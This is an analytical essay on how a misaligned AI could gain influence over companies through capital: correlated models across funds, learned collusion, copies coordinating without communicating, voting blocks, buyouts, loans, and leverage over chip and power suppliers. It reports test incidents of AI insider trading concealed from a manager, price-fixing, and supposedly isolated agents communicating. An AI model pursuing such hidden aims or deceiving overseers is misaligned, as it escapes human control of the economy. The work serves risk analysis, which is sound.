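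Standard Signal, a New York hedge fund, comes closest to the allocator in the argument, because AI handles every trade. According to *No human in the loop* (Knab, 2026), the fund reports a Sharpe ratio above 3, which is the average return above a safe rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Multiplying this ratio by the square root of the number of years gives a t-statistic, so a ratio of 3 reaches the usual threshold of 2 in little more than five months. But if forty funds with no skill had started at the same time, about one of them would probably have had a record that good by luck, and successful funds are the most likely to publish their results.

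Some investors who use AI are less impressed. Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, told Hedgeweek that AI tools often find signals that greatly improve a strategy in simulations but add much less in live trading. He also said they are poor at coming up with new ideas. Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management argued that large firms keep an advantage from data that nobody can buy, including his own firm's twenty years of live records. He runs a $30 billion business that benefits from this advantage, so he isn't a neutral judge.

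AI has probably helped some funds beat human rivals, but nobody has shown that an AI-run fund can beat the market for many years while managing hundreds of billions of dollars. A smaller fund could still use its extra returns to pay for a hidden aim while they lasted.

### If the rivals are equally capable

Equally skilled rivals would take away the AI's extra returns, because investors cannot all beat each other. An AI that gave up one percentage point of return a year for its own aims would then fall from 5 per cent of all capital to 4.1 per cent in 20 years, instead of rising to 6 per cent. Capable rivals would also quickly sell it shares when it overpaid and buy them when it sold too cheaply, so its effect on share prices might shrink towards the tiny effect in Berk and van Binsbergen's model. A profitable company that it refused to fund would find other money sooner.

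But Alchian's race favours the AI if its rivals also give up returns to pursue their own aims. If every allocator gives up a percentage point of return a year, none falls behind the others, even if their aims differ. Rivals that rely on the same model might even share its aims.

Better rival investors would also do little to stop an AI from using an index fund's votes for its own ends, since this would barely reduce the fund's returns. They couldn't easily stop it from subsidising an unprofitable project either, because they could outbid it only by accepting an even bigger loss.

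## When many funds rely on the same AI models

Rival investors limit an allocator's power only when they decide differently from it. Suppose a company applies for a loan to five banks, each of which refuses 30 per cent of similar applicants. If the banks decide independently, all five will refuse about one such company in 400. If they all follow the same AI model's decisions, all five will refuse the same 30 per cent, although no bank has become stricter.

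Hundreds of funds might each own too little of a company to influence it, yet act alike because they use the same few AI models. The models might share errors and so overrate the same companies. Trading algorithms might learn by trial and error that competing less is more profitable. Or copies of a misaligned AI at different firms might deliberately pursue the same aim.

### Two hundred small tilts

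Suppose 200 funds each use an AI system that can raise or lower the fund's holding in a company by 0.05 per cent of the company's shares. If all the systems favour the company, the funds together buy 10 per cent of it, as much as one large block.

Now suppose that only a fifth of each AI's tilt comes from the model they share, and the rest from each fund's own data and instructions. The shared part leads every fund to buy 0.01 per cent, or 2 per cent in total. The other 0.04 per cent leads some funds to buy and others to sell, so most of it cancels out:

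typical size of what remains = 0.04% × √200 ≈ 0.6%

The funds together would therefore buy between 1.4 and 2.6 per cent of the company in about two cases out of three. The table compares the funds with a single block, using the higher estimate of how much buying moves prices and assuming that a quarter of the change reaches the discount rate. The voting figures are for a case in which 40 of the 200 funds follow the shared model and the other 160 vote independently.

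| | One 10% block | 200 funds, a fifth of the tilt shared |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought | 10% | about 2% |
| Fall in the return shareholders require | 67 basis points | 13 basis points |
| Extra yearly investment by a company with $10 billion of capital | $13 million | $2.6 million |
| Chance of winning a vote, all others small | over 99% | 74% |
| Chance of winning a vote, three rivals hold 8% | 76% | 56% |

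The funds have much less influence than the block, but they avoid most of the limits on it. None of them reaches the 5 per cent holding that must be disclosed or comes near the threshold that triggers a poison pill. At a company worth $50 billion, each fund's share of the common tilt is $5 million, which no client would question. The common tilt grows in proportion to the number of funds, while the sum of their independent tilts grows only with the square root of that number. With 1,000 funds, the common tilt would reach 10 per cent of the company and the independent tilts would typically add up to about 1.3 per cent.

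### What language models favour

Real funds would share more or less of the tilt depending on the models. Several researchers have tested language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to see which investments they favor.

In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models equally strong arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large American companies. Each model had to choose between buying and selling ten times per company. They scored each model from 0, if it chose to buy as often as to sell, to 1, if it always made the same choice. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 on average for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.43 and 0.40. Four of the six models also had significant gaps of about 0.2 between their highest- and lowest-scoring sectors. The highest-scoring sector was technology for DeepSeek, utilities for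 Qwen, and energy for Llama and Gemini.

Lee and colleagues describe these results as preferences for large companies and certain sectors. But a model that always chose to sell would also score 1, so the scores measure how consistently a model chooses, not whether it chooses to buy or sell. Selecting each model's highest- and lowest-scoring sectors before comparing them also makes a significant gap more likely to appear by chance.

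*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models by asking for investment recommendations with 16,200 prompts, five times each. It measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if a model recommends everything equally and close to 1 if it puts nearly all the money into a few products. The index averaged 0.95 for shares. Apple and Microsoft were favourites across the models, and prompts designed to reduce the bias did not remove it. But an ordinary index fund also puts far more into Apple and Microsoft than into most companies. The models' influence would depend on how far they depart from a benchmark, which the Gini index does not measure.

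Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. More recent work finds other biases, not all in the same direction. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on pairs of opposite scenarios and found that 14 were too optimistic, while Anthropic's frontier models were too pessimistic. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites research in which American models made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models also often recommended similar investments to different people. Letting the models search the web spread the money more widely but made the advice less personal.

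A model might also favour its own developer. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models matched positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives far more often than with competitors'. When researchers gave a model a false identity, it favoured that identity instead. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found no such effect when four models scored cybersecurity spending plans labelled with their own names. The average change in score over 108 comparisons was zero. Neither study tested how models value their developers' shares, which matters in practice now that Anthropic has listed and a fund can ask Claude whether to buy its shares.

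### Whether models make the same mistakes

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large companies, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. On days when all three made a call on the same share, they all said to buy it 97 per cent of the time in calm markets and 96 per cent after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96. By a standard formula, this made the three models worth little more than one independent adviser:

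3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) ≈ 1.03

The correlation is so high largely because models that give the same answer must be right or wrong together. The calculation also leaves out days when a model recommended holding. DeepSeek recommended selling in more than a quarter of all its calls, so the models disagreed more than the headline figure suggests. Zhang, who also made calls by hand, recommended buying in 830 of 833, so the choice of shares may explain the optimism just as well as the models do. Claude recommended buying in 98 per cent of its calls, although *OptimismBench* found that the best models from Claude's developer were pessimistic.

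Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, ran a more controlled test. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed each model's response to the gap between the price and the true value, and compared the remainder. More capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. About half the variance in the remainder was common to the models. Variance is a squared measure, so half of it corresponds to about 70 per cent of a tilt's size. On that basis, the 200 funds in the example would typically move about 7 per cent of the company's shares together, instead of 2 per cent.

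That is probably too high. The scenarios also varied recent price movements and analysts' opinions, so good models may have traded alike because they responded sensibly to the same evidence. The test used an imaginary asset, so it can't show that the models would favour the same real companies.

In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that adding language models brought the price closer to the true value. The result reversed when every model read eight comments claiming that the official estimate of value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only language models traded after reading these comments, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with traders who acted at random. Anyone who controlled what the models read could therefore influence all their trades without owning any shares.

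Trades by different models can also cancel each other out. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, put five agents from each of three model families in one simulated market and changed only the wording of company news. When news of a share issue was reworded, Qwen sold more, Mistral bought more and Llama sold less, so total net orders hardly changed. But when an explanation was added to an announcement of job cuts, Mistral's share of orders rose from 17.5 to 57.4 per cent and the market switched from net selling to net buying. A market with three model families can therefore behave for a while as if it had only one. The models tested were small and old, and newer ones may respond less to wording.

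*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 agents that build portfolios in different ways, and warns that a shared base model could turn them into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several models and adding mathematical methods that don't use a language model. If Ross and colleagues are right that capable models from different developers reason in similar ways, the mathematical methods would help more than using several models.

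### A small number of suppliers

Funds have few suppliers of AI models and computing power to choose from. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reports in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that the supply of AI chips is the most concentrated, followed by cloud computing, and that the market for large models appears to be growing more concentrated too. It adds that cheaper models which firms can run on their own computers may reduce dependence on these suppliers. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members from banks, technology companies and universities also describe few alternatives for models and computing power. They warn that correlated errors could spread slowly and become visible only to someone comparing many firms.

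The Financial Stability Board surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that only a few collected data on whether AI makes investors move together. The Board also lists misaligned AI as a risk but found it hard to name an indicator that would reveal misalignment. The Bank of England has started testing whether AI agents would herd in financial markets, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

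Regulators mainly fear a crash. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that firms using advanced AI could take similar positions and react alike under stress, making a shock worse. If many funds instead slowly moved their investments towards one industry, they would not cause a sudden crisis, so tests designed to detect panic selling could easily miss the shift.

### Why funds might still choose differently

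Two funds that use the same model rarely use it the same way. They give it different data and instructions, and their mandates allow different investments. They also compete, so a fund has good reason to change a system that only repeats what its rivals' systems recommend. Li and Bandyopadhyay cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than human professionals had in the original version of the experiment.

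Crowding is also expensive, as the forced sale of AI shares in July 2026 showed. Funds can crowd into the same shares without sharing a model. In October 2025 Axios' *AI is making hedge funds unable to hedge* reported that hedge funds' returns over the previous year had a correlation of 0.955 with the S&P 500, close to the highest on record, partly because so many funds had bought the same AI shares. So even if 200 funds held shares in the same company, it would be hard to prove that a model was responsible.

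The cost of crowding restrains large positions much more than small ones. If the 200 funds buy 2 per cent of a company and push its price up by 4 per cent, and the rise fades over five years, they lose about 0.8 per cent a year on those shares. For a fund with only $5 million in the common tilt, that is $40,000 a year. Voting carries no such cost, so a shared model could most easily create a large bloc through votes.

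### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which algorithms learned to trade by trial and error. In the basic version, two algorithms are given an asset's end-of-round value in advance and choose how much to buy or sell. Other traders act at random, some investors respond only to the price, and a dealer sets the price after seeing the total orders. The algorithms can't communicate, and each tries to maximise its own profit.

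If both algorithms trade heavily on their information, the price moves close to the asset's true value and leaves them little profit. Both would earn more if they traded lightly, but then either could gain for a round by trading more. The algorithms still learned to trade lightly, in two ways.

When there is little random trading and many investors respond only to the price, last round's price shows whether someone traded heavily. After a large price move, both trading algorithms switched to heavy trading for a while, which removed the reward for trading heavily while the other held back.

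When there is a lot of random trading, the price reveals too little for this to work. Instead, both algorithms learn to trade too cautiously, which raises their joint profits. A heavy order loses a lot of money if random traders happen to trade in the same direction as the algorithm. The algorithm then avoids heavy orders and never discovers that it was merely unlucky. After a lucky heavy order, it repeats the order and eventually finds out that the luck was temporary. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

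The algorithms needed 20 million to 50 billion rounds to settle on stable strategies. At one trade a second during market hours, that would take three to 8,500 years, though firms can train algorithms in simulated markets first. Newer methods may be much faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that two algorithms setting product prices could learn to collude within 50,000 rounds. But real markets have many more traders, and adding traders reduced collusion in the simulations.

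Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these algorithms have none. The distinction matters in law because competition authorities usually look for communication or shared intent, but the extra profit is the same whether or not the behavior counts as collusion.

Learned collusion affects control of companies only indirectly. The algorithms in these simulations trade for profit, regardless of which companies grow. But because they trade cautiously, prices stay further from true value. If a misaligned AI pushed up a company's share price, rivals that had learned to trade cautiously would be slower to push it back down.

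### Copies that coordinate on purpose

Copies of a misaligned AI could have far more joint influence if they shared an aim and acted on it. The 200 funds would then share all of their tilt and amount to a 10 per cent block. The copies might not need to communicate. If each wanted the world to have more computing capacity, each could work out separately that the others would probably favour the same few chipmakers, and vote for the same directors.

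Nobody has shown AI systems doing this with real investments, but some have behaved badly with money in tests. In 2023 Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio under pressure to make profits. It often traded on an inside tip that it knew it should not use, then hid the reason from its manager. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on business tasks, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded rival agents to fix prices in a simulated vending-machine market. It had been told to make as much money as it could, so the price-fixing served its assigned goal and is not evidence of a hidden one. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other during an evaluation.

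Copies at competing funds would face obstacles that these agents did not. Each would have a different mandate and instructions to beat the others, and its employer could read its messages. If the copies didn't message one another, they would have to guess each other's choices, and with each wrong guess, fewer funds would share the tilt.

A regulator with data from all the funds could look for a common pattern in their purchases, as a client could within one portfolio. But an error in a shared model could produce the same pattern as a hidden aim. To tell the two apart, the regulator would have to test the model itself, for example by giving it a choice between investments that differed only in whether they served the suspected aim.

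## What share and what type of capital would be enough

How much capital an AI would need depends on whether it sells shares, votes them or supplies new money. AI systems that decide trades by themselves probably manage only a few billion dollars today, although nobody keeps a proper count.

### What AI directs today

Standard Signal, a fund where AI handles every trade, is the clearest case of an AI directing money by itself. AI also does the research behind the trades, according to *Standard Signal*, a profile published by Y Combinator, which invested in the fund. Y Combinator's *Jobs at Standard Signal* lists the firm as founded in 2026 with a team of one, so the fund is probably tiny.

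Numerai is bigger, at more than $900 million, but harder to classify. Hedgeweek reports that it uses AI to build trading signals, improve its risk models and help construct its portfolio, though a person could still approve every trade. The same doubt applies to Baiont Quant, a $4 billion Chinese fund. In Hedgeweek's *Baiont Quant founder builds operating system for AI agents*, the founder says the fund uses AI to mine data, develop strategies and execute trades.

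Angelo Calvello writes in Institutional Investor's *Eighteen Months ago, I Wrote About How AI Agents Could Be Used* (2026) that most managers who advertise AI agents use them to run their firms more efficiently, not to make investment decisions. He describes one exception, the Swiss firm Smart Wealth, which he advises without pay. In the 2000s, its founder built an earlier version of the system that helped manage an industrial company's pension fund without a person intervening in its decisions. This kind of delegation is therefore about two decades old and did not need language models.

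Firms where AI helps people make investment decisions manage far more money. Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group, which together manage well over $300 billion, are expanding their use of AI in research and operations while warning against relying on it too much, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use*.

Numerai and Baiont together manage about $5 billion, or 0.003 per cent of the value of the world's listed shares. Counting all of China's quant funds would raise the total to about $390 billion, or 0.25 per cent, at the exchange rate in Hedgeweek's *Chinese hedge fund assets hit record $1.37tn* (2026). The lower figure is probably closer to the share that AI manages, because many quant funds follow rules that people wrote. But it may leave out private firms that don't disclose how they trade.

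### How large $100 billion is

Suppose an AI controlled $100 billion and nobody had to approve its decisions. That is more than a hundred times what Numerai manages. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund assets edge to record $5.64tn* (2026) reports that hedge fund firms managing over $5 billion took in a net $113.7 billion from clients in the first nine months of 2026. An AI-run firm would have needed nearly all of that money to reach $100 billion.

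The same sum is trivial in some markets and large in others:

| Pool of capital | Size | $100 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shares worldwide | $159 trillion | 0.06% |
| Private equity | $6.8 trillion | 1.5% |
| Hedge funds | $5.64 trillion | 1.8% |
| Private debt | $3.8 trillion | 2.6% |
| Venture capital | $3.6 trillion | 2.8% |
| Share sales by companies and large holders, first half of 2026 | $729 billion | 14% |

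The total for listed shares comes from IANS's *India's share in global market cap rises to one-year high* (2026), which put American shares at $79.7 trillion, or 50.1 per cent of the world's. Such totals are rough. For 2025, the World Federation of Exchanges' *New WFE Data* (2026) gave $151.9 trillion and the American industry group SIFMA (2026) gave $157.8 trillion, a difference of nearly sixty times the AI's fund. The private-market figures are for 2025 and come from *2030 Private Market Horizons* (Schwartz and Fullerton, 2026).

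The figure for share sales, from ION Analytics' *AI drives global deal surge in first half* (2026), includes the $86.2 billion that the rocket company SpaceX raised when it listed. The AI could have bought that entire offering with its $100 billion, but it could make only one purchase of that size, because its money is a fixed sum and companies sell new shares every year.

### Five ways to invest it

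The firm operating the AI could overrule it at once if it saw a reason to, so the table covers the other people who could obstruct it, including those who did not know the AI was misaligned. The stakes and times are estimates, and the paragraphs below explain the assumptions.

| Where the money goes | What it buys | Likely influence | Who could stop it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All listed shares | 0.06% of every company | Almost none | Clients | Days, if they can withdraw daily |
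| Blocks in $50 billion companies | 10% of about 18 companies | Moderate, if other shareholders agree | Boards and other shareholders | A day to adopt a poison pill, or the next vote |
| Buyouts | All of three $50 billion companies, with borrowing | Full control | Sellers, lenders and regulators, before the deal closes | Months |
| Start-ups | 20% of about 2,000 companies | Strong while they need money | Founders and other investors | Before signing, or at the next funding round |
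| Loans | $1 billion of debt at each of 100 companies | Strong after a broken covenant | Other lenders, by refinancing the loan | Weeks or months |

If the fund were spread across every listed company, it would own $31 million of a company worth $50 billion. It would lose any shareholder vote unless most other shareholders already agreed with it. Gabaix and Koijen's estimate implies that moving the money from bonds into shares would raise the value of all shares by about $500 billion, or 0.3 per cent. If shares have a duration of 30, that would lower the return shareholders require from every company by one basis point.

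Twenty blocks of 10 per cent would cost $100 billion at today's prices. But if buying 1 per cent of a company raises its price by 2 per cent, the AI would pay about 10 per cent extra on average and could afford only 18 blocks with the same money. Each block would be about 5 per cent of the fund and 10 per cent of the company's votes, close to the most that American law allows a diversified fund. An ordinary mandate is much stricter and would rule this portfolio out because of its tracking error. This would be about 7 per cent even if company-specific risks were uncorrelated, and over 17 per cent with a correlation of 0.3. The limit for Norway's oil fund is 1.25 per cent.

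If each company had $10 billion of capital, the 18 blocks would increase the companies' combined investment by roughly $230 million a year through their effect on share prices. The AI would have more influence through its votes. A poison pill would stop it from buying more shares, but not from voting those it already held.

A buyout fund that borrowed 60 per cent of each purchase price could spend $250 billion. At 30 per cent above the market price, a $50 billion company would cost $65 billion, so the fund could buy three such companies. Each deal would be larger than the $55 billion purchase of the games company Electronic Arts, which PE Insights' *Record-scale deals, shrinking DPI* lists among the very large deals behind the recent recovery in buyouts. Regulators, lenders and journalists would examine all three for months.

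Buying smaller companies would attract less attention. Schwartz and Fullerton's figures imply that the 150 or so largest American private equity deals of 2025 averaged about $4 billion, and the AI could buy around sixty companies of that size. It might not have to buy any if it took over decisions at a private equity firm, because it would then control the companies the firm's funds already own. Schwartz and Fullerton count more than 13,000 companies that private equity funds own and have yet to sell.

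An investment of $50 million might buy 20 per cent of a start-up and the role of lead investor, who negotiates the terms. The AI could do this 2,000 times and read every company's board papers, which no human firm could manage. But venture rounds usually have several investors, so it would seldom have control on its own. Its position would be strongest outside the most fashionable part of the market. Schwartz and Fullerton report that venture fundraising has fallen sharply and that a few AI-linked firms receive most of it, which leaves other start-ups with fewer investors to turn to.

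The loans would give the AI no special rights until a borrower breached a covenant. In the older American data, 10 to 20 per cent of companies reported a breach each year, which would be 10 to 20 of the AI's 100 borrowers. If each had $2 billion of capital and no other lender, the measured effect of a breach implies that it would cut its quarterly investment by $46 million. Across 10 to 20 companies, that is $460 million to $920 million in a single quarter, well above the yearly effect of the blocks on share prices. Modern loans with looser covenants would produce fewer breaches.

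A healthy borrower could switch to another lender. Private funds had about $4.4 trillion that they had raised but not yet invested in September 2025, according to PitchBook's *Q1 2026 Global Private Market Fundraising Report* (2026). That is 44 times the size of the AI's fund, though not all of it is for lending.

### The thresholds

Berk and van Binsbergen expect voting and majority stakes to require a smaller proportion of capital than divestment does. The gap is very large:

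| Aim | What it takes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the cost of capital by one point for a large group of companies | 72–82% of all investors' wealth | Calculated from a model |
| Do the same to one company | Selling 15% of its shares | Calculated from a disputed price response |
| Win some concessions from a board | About 6% of the shares | Measured in activist campaigns |
| Win a close vote | 10% of the votes | Calculated |
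| Defeat a board that has 80% of the other votes | 37.5%, or 26% if holders of 30% of the shares stay away | Calculated |
| Control a company in practice | About a third of the votes | Judged |
| Control it for certain | More than half the votes | Company law |
| Make a borrower cut its spending | All or most of its debt, and a broken covenant | Measured |
| Restrict a whole industry's borrowing | Lenders that supplied about 60% of its debt | Measured once, for coal |
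| Shape a start-up's plans | About 20%, a veto and a say in the next round | Judged |

The range in the top row reflects two definitions of the targeted companies. The required share is 82 per cent with Berk and van Binsbergen's main inputs and 72 per cent with their narrower group, which is less like the rest of the market. In the American market alone, 72 per cent would be about $57 trillion. Selling 15 per cent of one $50 billion company requires only $7.5 billion of shares, but the AI must own them first, and buying them would have pushed the price up.

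The 6 per cent figure for activists is the easiest to misread, because activists mostly ask for things that other shareholders also want. An AI asking for something that few other shareholders want would probably need closer to the 37.5 per cent.

One model gives a much lower threshold for selling shares. *Divestment may burst the carbon bubble if investors' beliefs tip* (2019) finds that 10 to 20 per cent of investors could start a collapse in the value of fossil fuel companies by selling on moral grounds. The threshold is lower because investors' expectations can tip towards strict climate policy, which makes those with no moral objection want to sell too. In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, the other investors instead buy whatever is slightly cheap.

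That could happen, but mainly because investors fear regulation. By early 2019, institutions with $7.93 trillion in assets had publicly pledged to sell at least some of their fossil fuel holdings. A misaligned AI that sold in secret would have no such campaign behind it, and most of its targets would face no threatened law that could make other investors nervous.

### What matters besides the amount

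Whether the AI can make trading and voting decisions itself probably matters most. An AI that cannot place a trade or cast a vote has to persuade someone who can, and that person can refuse. AI has only this advisory role for most of the money it helps manage today.

Concentration changes the result more than any other feature in the comparison. The same $100 billion can buy 0.06 per cent of every company or 10 per cent of a few.

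The next factor is the company's need for money. For example, the effect of a covenant breach depended heavily on how easily the company could borrow elsewhere.

Voting rights matter less than how much a company needs the capital, because a founder with most of the votes can outvote all the other shareholders, and lenders can influence a company without having any votes. Voting rights would matter more for an AI that handled voting at the largest index fund managers, because it would control a large block of votes in most big companies even if it didn't decide where any money was invested.

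Whether clients can withdraw their money is the least important factor. Locked-up money gives an AI more time, but doesn't affect how much a company has to listen to it. The extra time matters most when the AI works through share prices, because companies take around a decade to adjust fully, and least in a buyout, which gives control immediately.

This ranking is a matter of judgement, and the features depend on one another. For example, a concentrated holding gives almost no influence if the shares are non-voting and the company is rich.

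### A few suppliers of chips or power

An AI with a narrow aim might not need to influence the whole economy. If it wanted more computing capacity, or wanted one developer to get chips before its rivals, it could concentrate on the few companies that everyone else depends on.

The best-known chip companies are too big for the AI to buy enough of their shares. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make much of the world's memory, each passed $1 trillion in market value in the first half of 2026, according to BusinessNow.mt's *Chip stocks lead the bull market*. The AI's entire fund would have bought less than 10 per cent of either. The family and affiliates behind Samsung own about a fifth of it, and SK Hynix's affiliate SK Square owns about a fifth of SK Hynix. If the holders of that fifth sided with the board at either company, an AI with 10 per cent would need 57 per cent of the remaining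 votes to win.

These companies also have plenty of money, so an investor who threatened to withhold funding would have no bargaining power. The industry body WSTS (2026) forecast chip sales of $1,655 billion for 2026, about double the 2025 total, and reported that memory sales in the second quarter had roughly quadrupled. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global markets add $4.1 trillion on AI boom despite Middle East war* (2026). In the quarter to October 2025, it kept about 56 per cent of its revenue as profit. At that rate, $81.6 billion of revenue would produce about $46 billion in profit, and Nvidia could earn as much as the AI's whole fund in under seven months.

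They are also already expanding quickly. An AI that wanted more chips would mostly be asking them to do what they were going to do anyway, which isn't influence. An AI that wanted fewer chips, or wanted chips sold to a favoured customer at a loss, would need control.

Power equipment looks more exposed. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, which many data-centre developers want for electricity. The three companies were together worth around $380 billion at the end of 2025. The AI could have bought about a fifth of each, allowing for the effect of its own buying on share prices.

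Such a stake would make it one of the largest shareholders in all three. Turbine makers have been wary of adding factories because earlier booms left them with too many. A big shareholder pressing for expansion might therefore change their plans, and other investors might agree while orders were strong. But the companies were profitable and had years of orders, so they did not need the AI's money. GE Vernova's board could also adopt a poison pill, and the German and Japanese governments can block large foreign holdings in companies they consider important to national security.

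Electricity companies are smaller but harder to buy. In May 2024 a Canadian pension investor and Global Infrastructure Partners, now part of BlackRock, agreed to buy Allete, the owner of a Minnesota utility, for $6.2 billion including debt. State regulators took until October 2025 to approve it. They also have a say in what a utility builds and charges, so even owning every share doesn't give an investor full control.

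Some essential suppliers are small enough to buy outright. Ajinomoto, a profitable Japanese company best known for seasoning, makes nearly all of the insulating film used in packaging advanced processors. It was worth roughly $25 billion in 2025. A 10 per cent block would have cost about $2.5 billion, and the whole company perhaps $33 billion with a takeover premium. An owner could do a lot of damage by slowing production, but could do less to speed up the industry, because more film would not help if some other part ran short. A foreign bid would probably face a government review. In 2018 the American president blocked Broadcom's $117 billion bid for the chip designer Qualcomm on national security grounds, when Broadcom was based in Singapore.

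The best narrow targets are important companies that are short of cash. In the AI supply chain, these are mostly companies building data centres with borrowed money. CoreWeave broke the terms of a $7.6 billion loan, which is less than a tenth of the AI's $100 billion, and a sole lender would have been in a stronger position than the group Blackstone led. CoreWeave could still have looked for another lender, and would probably have found one while investors were keen on AI. In a month like July 2026, when AI shares were falling, it might have had to accept the AI's terms.
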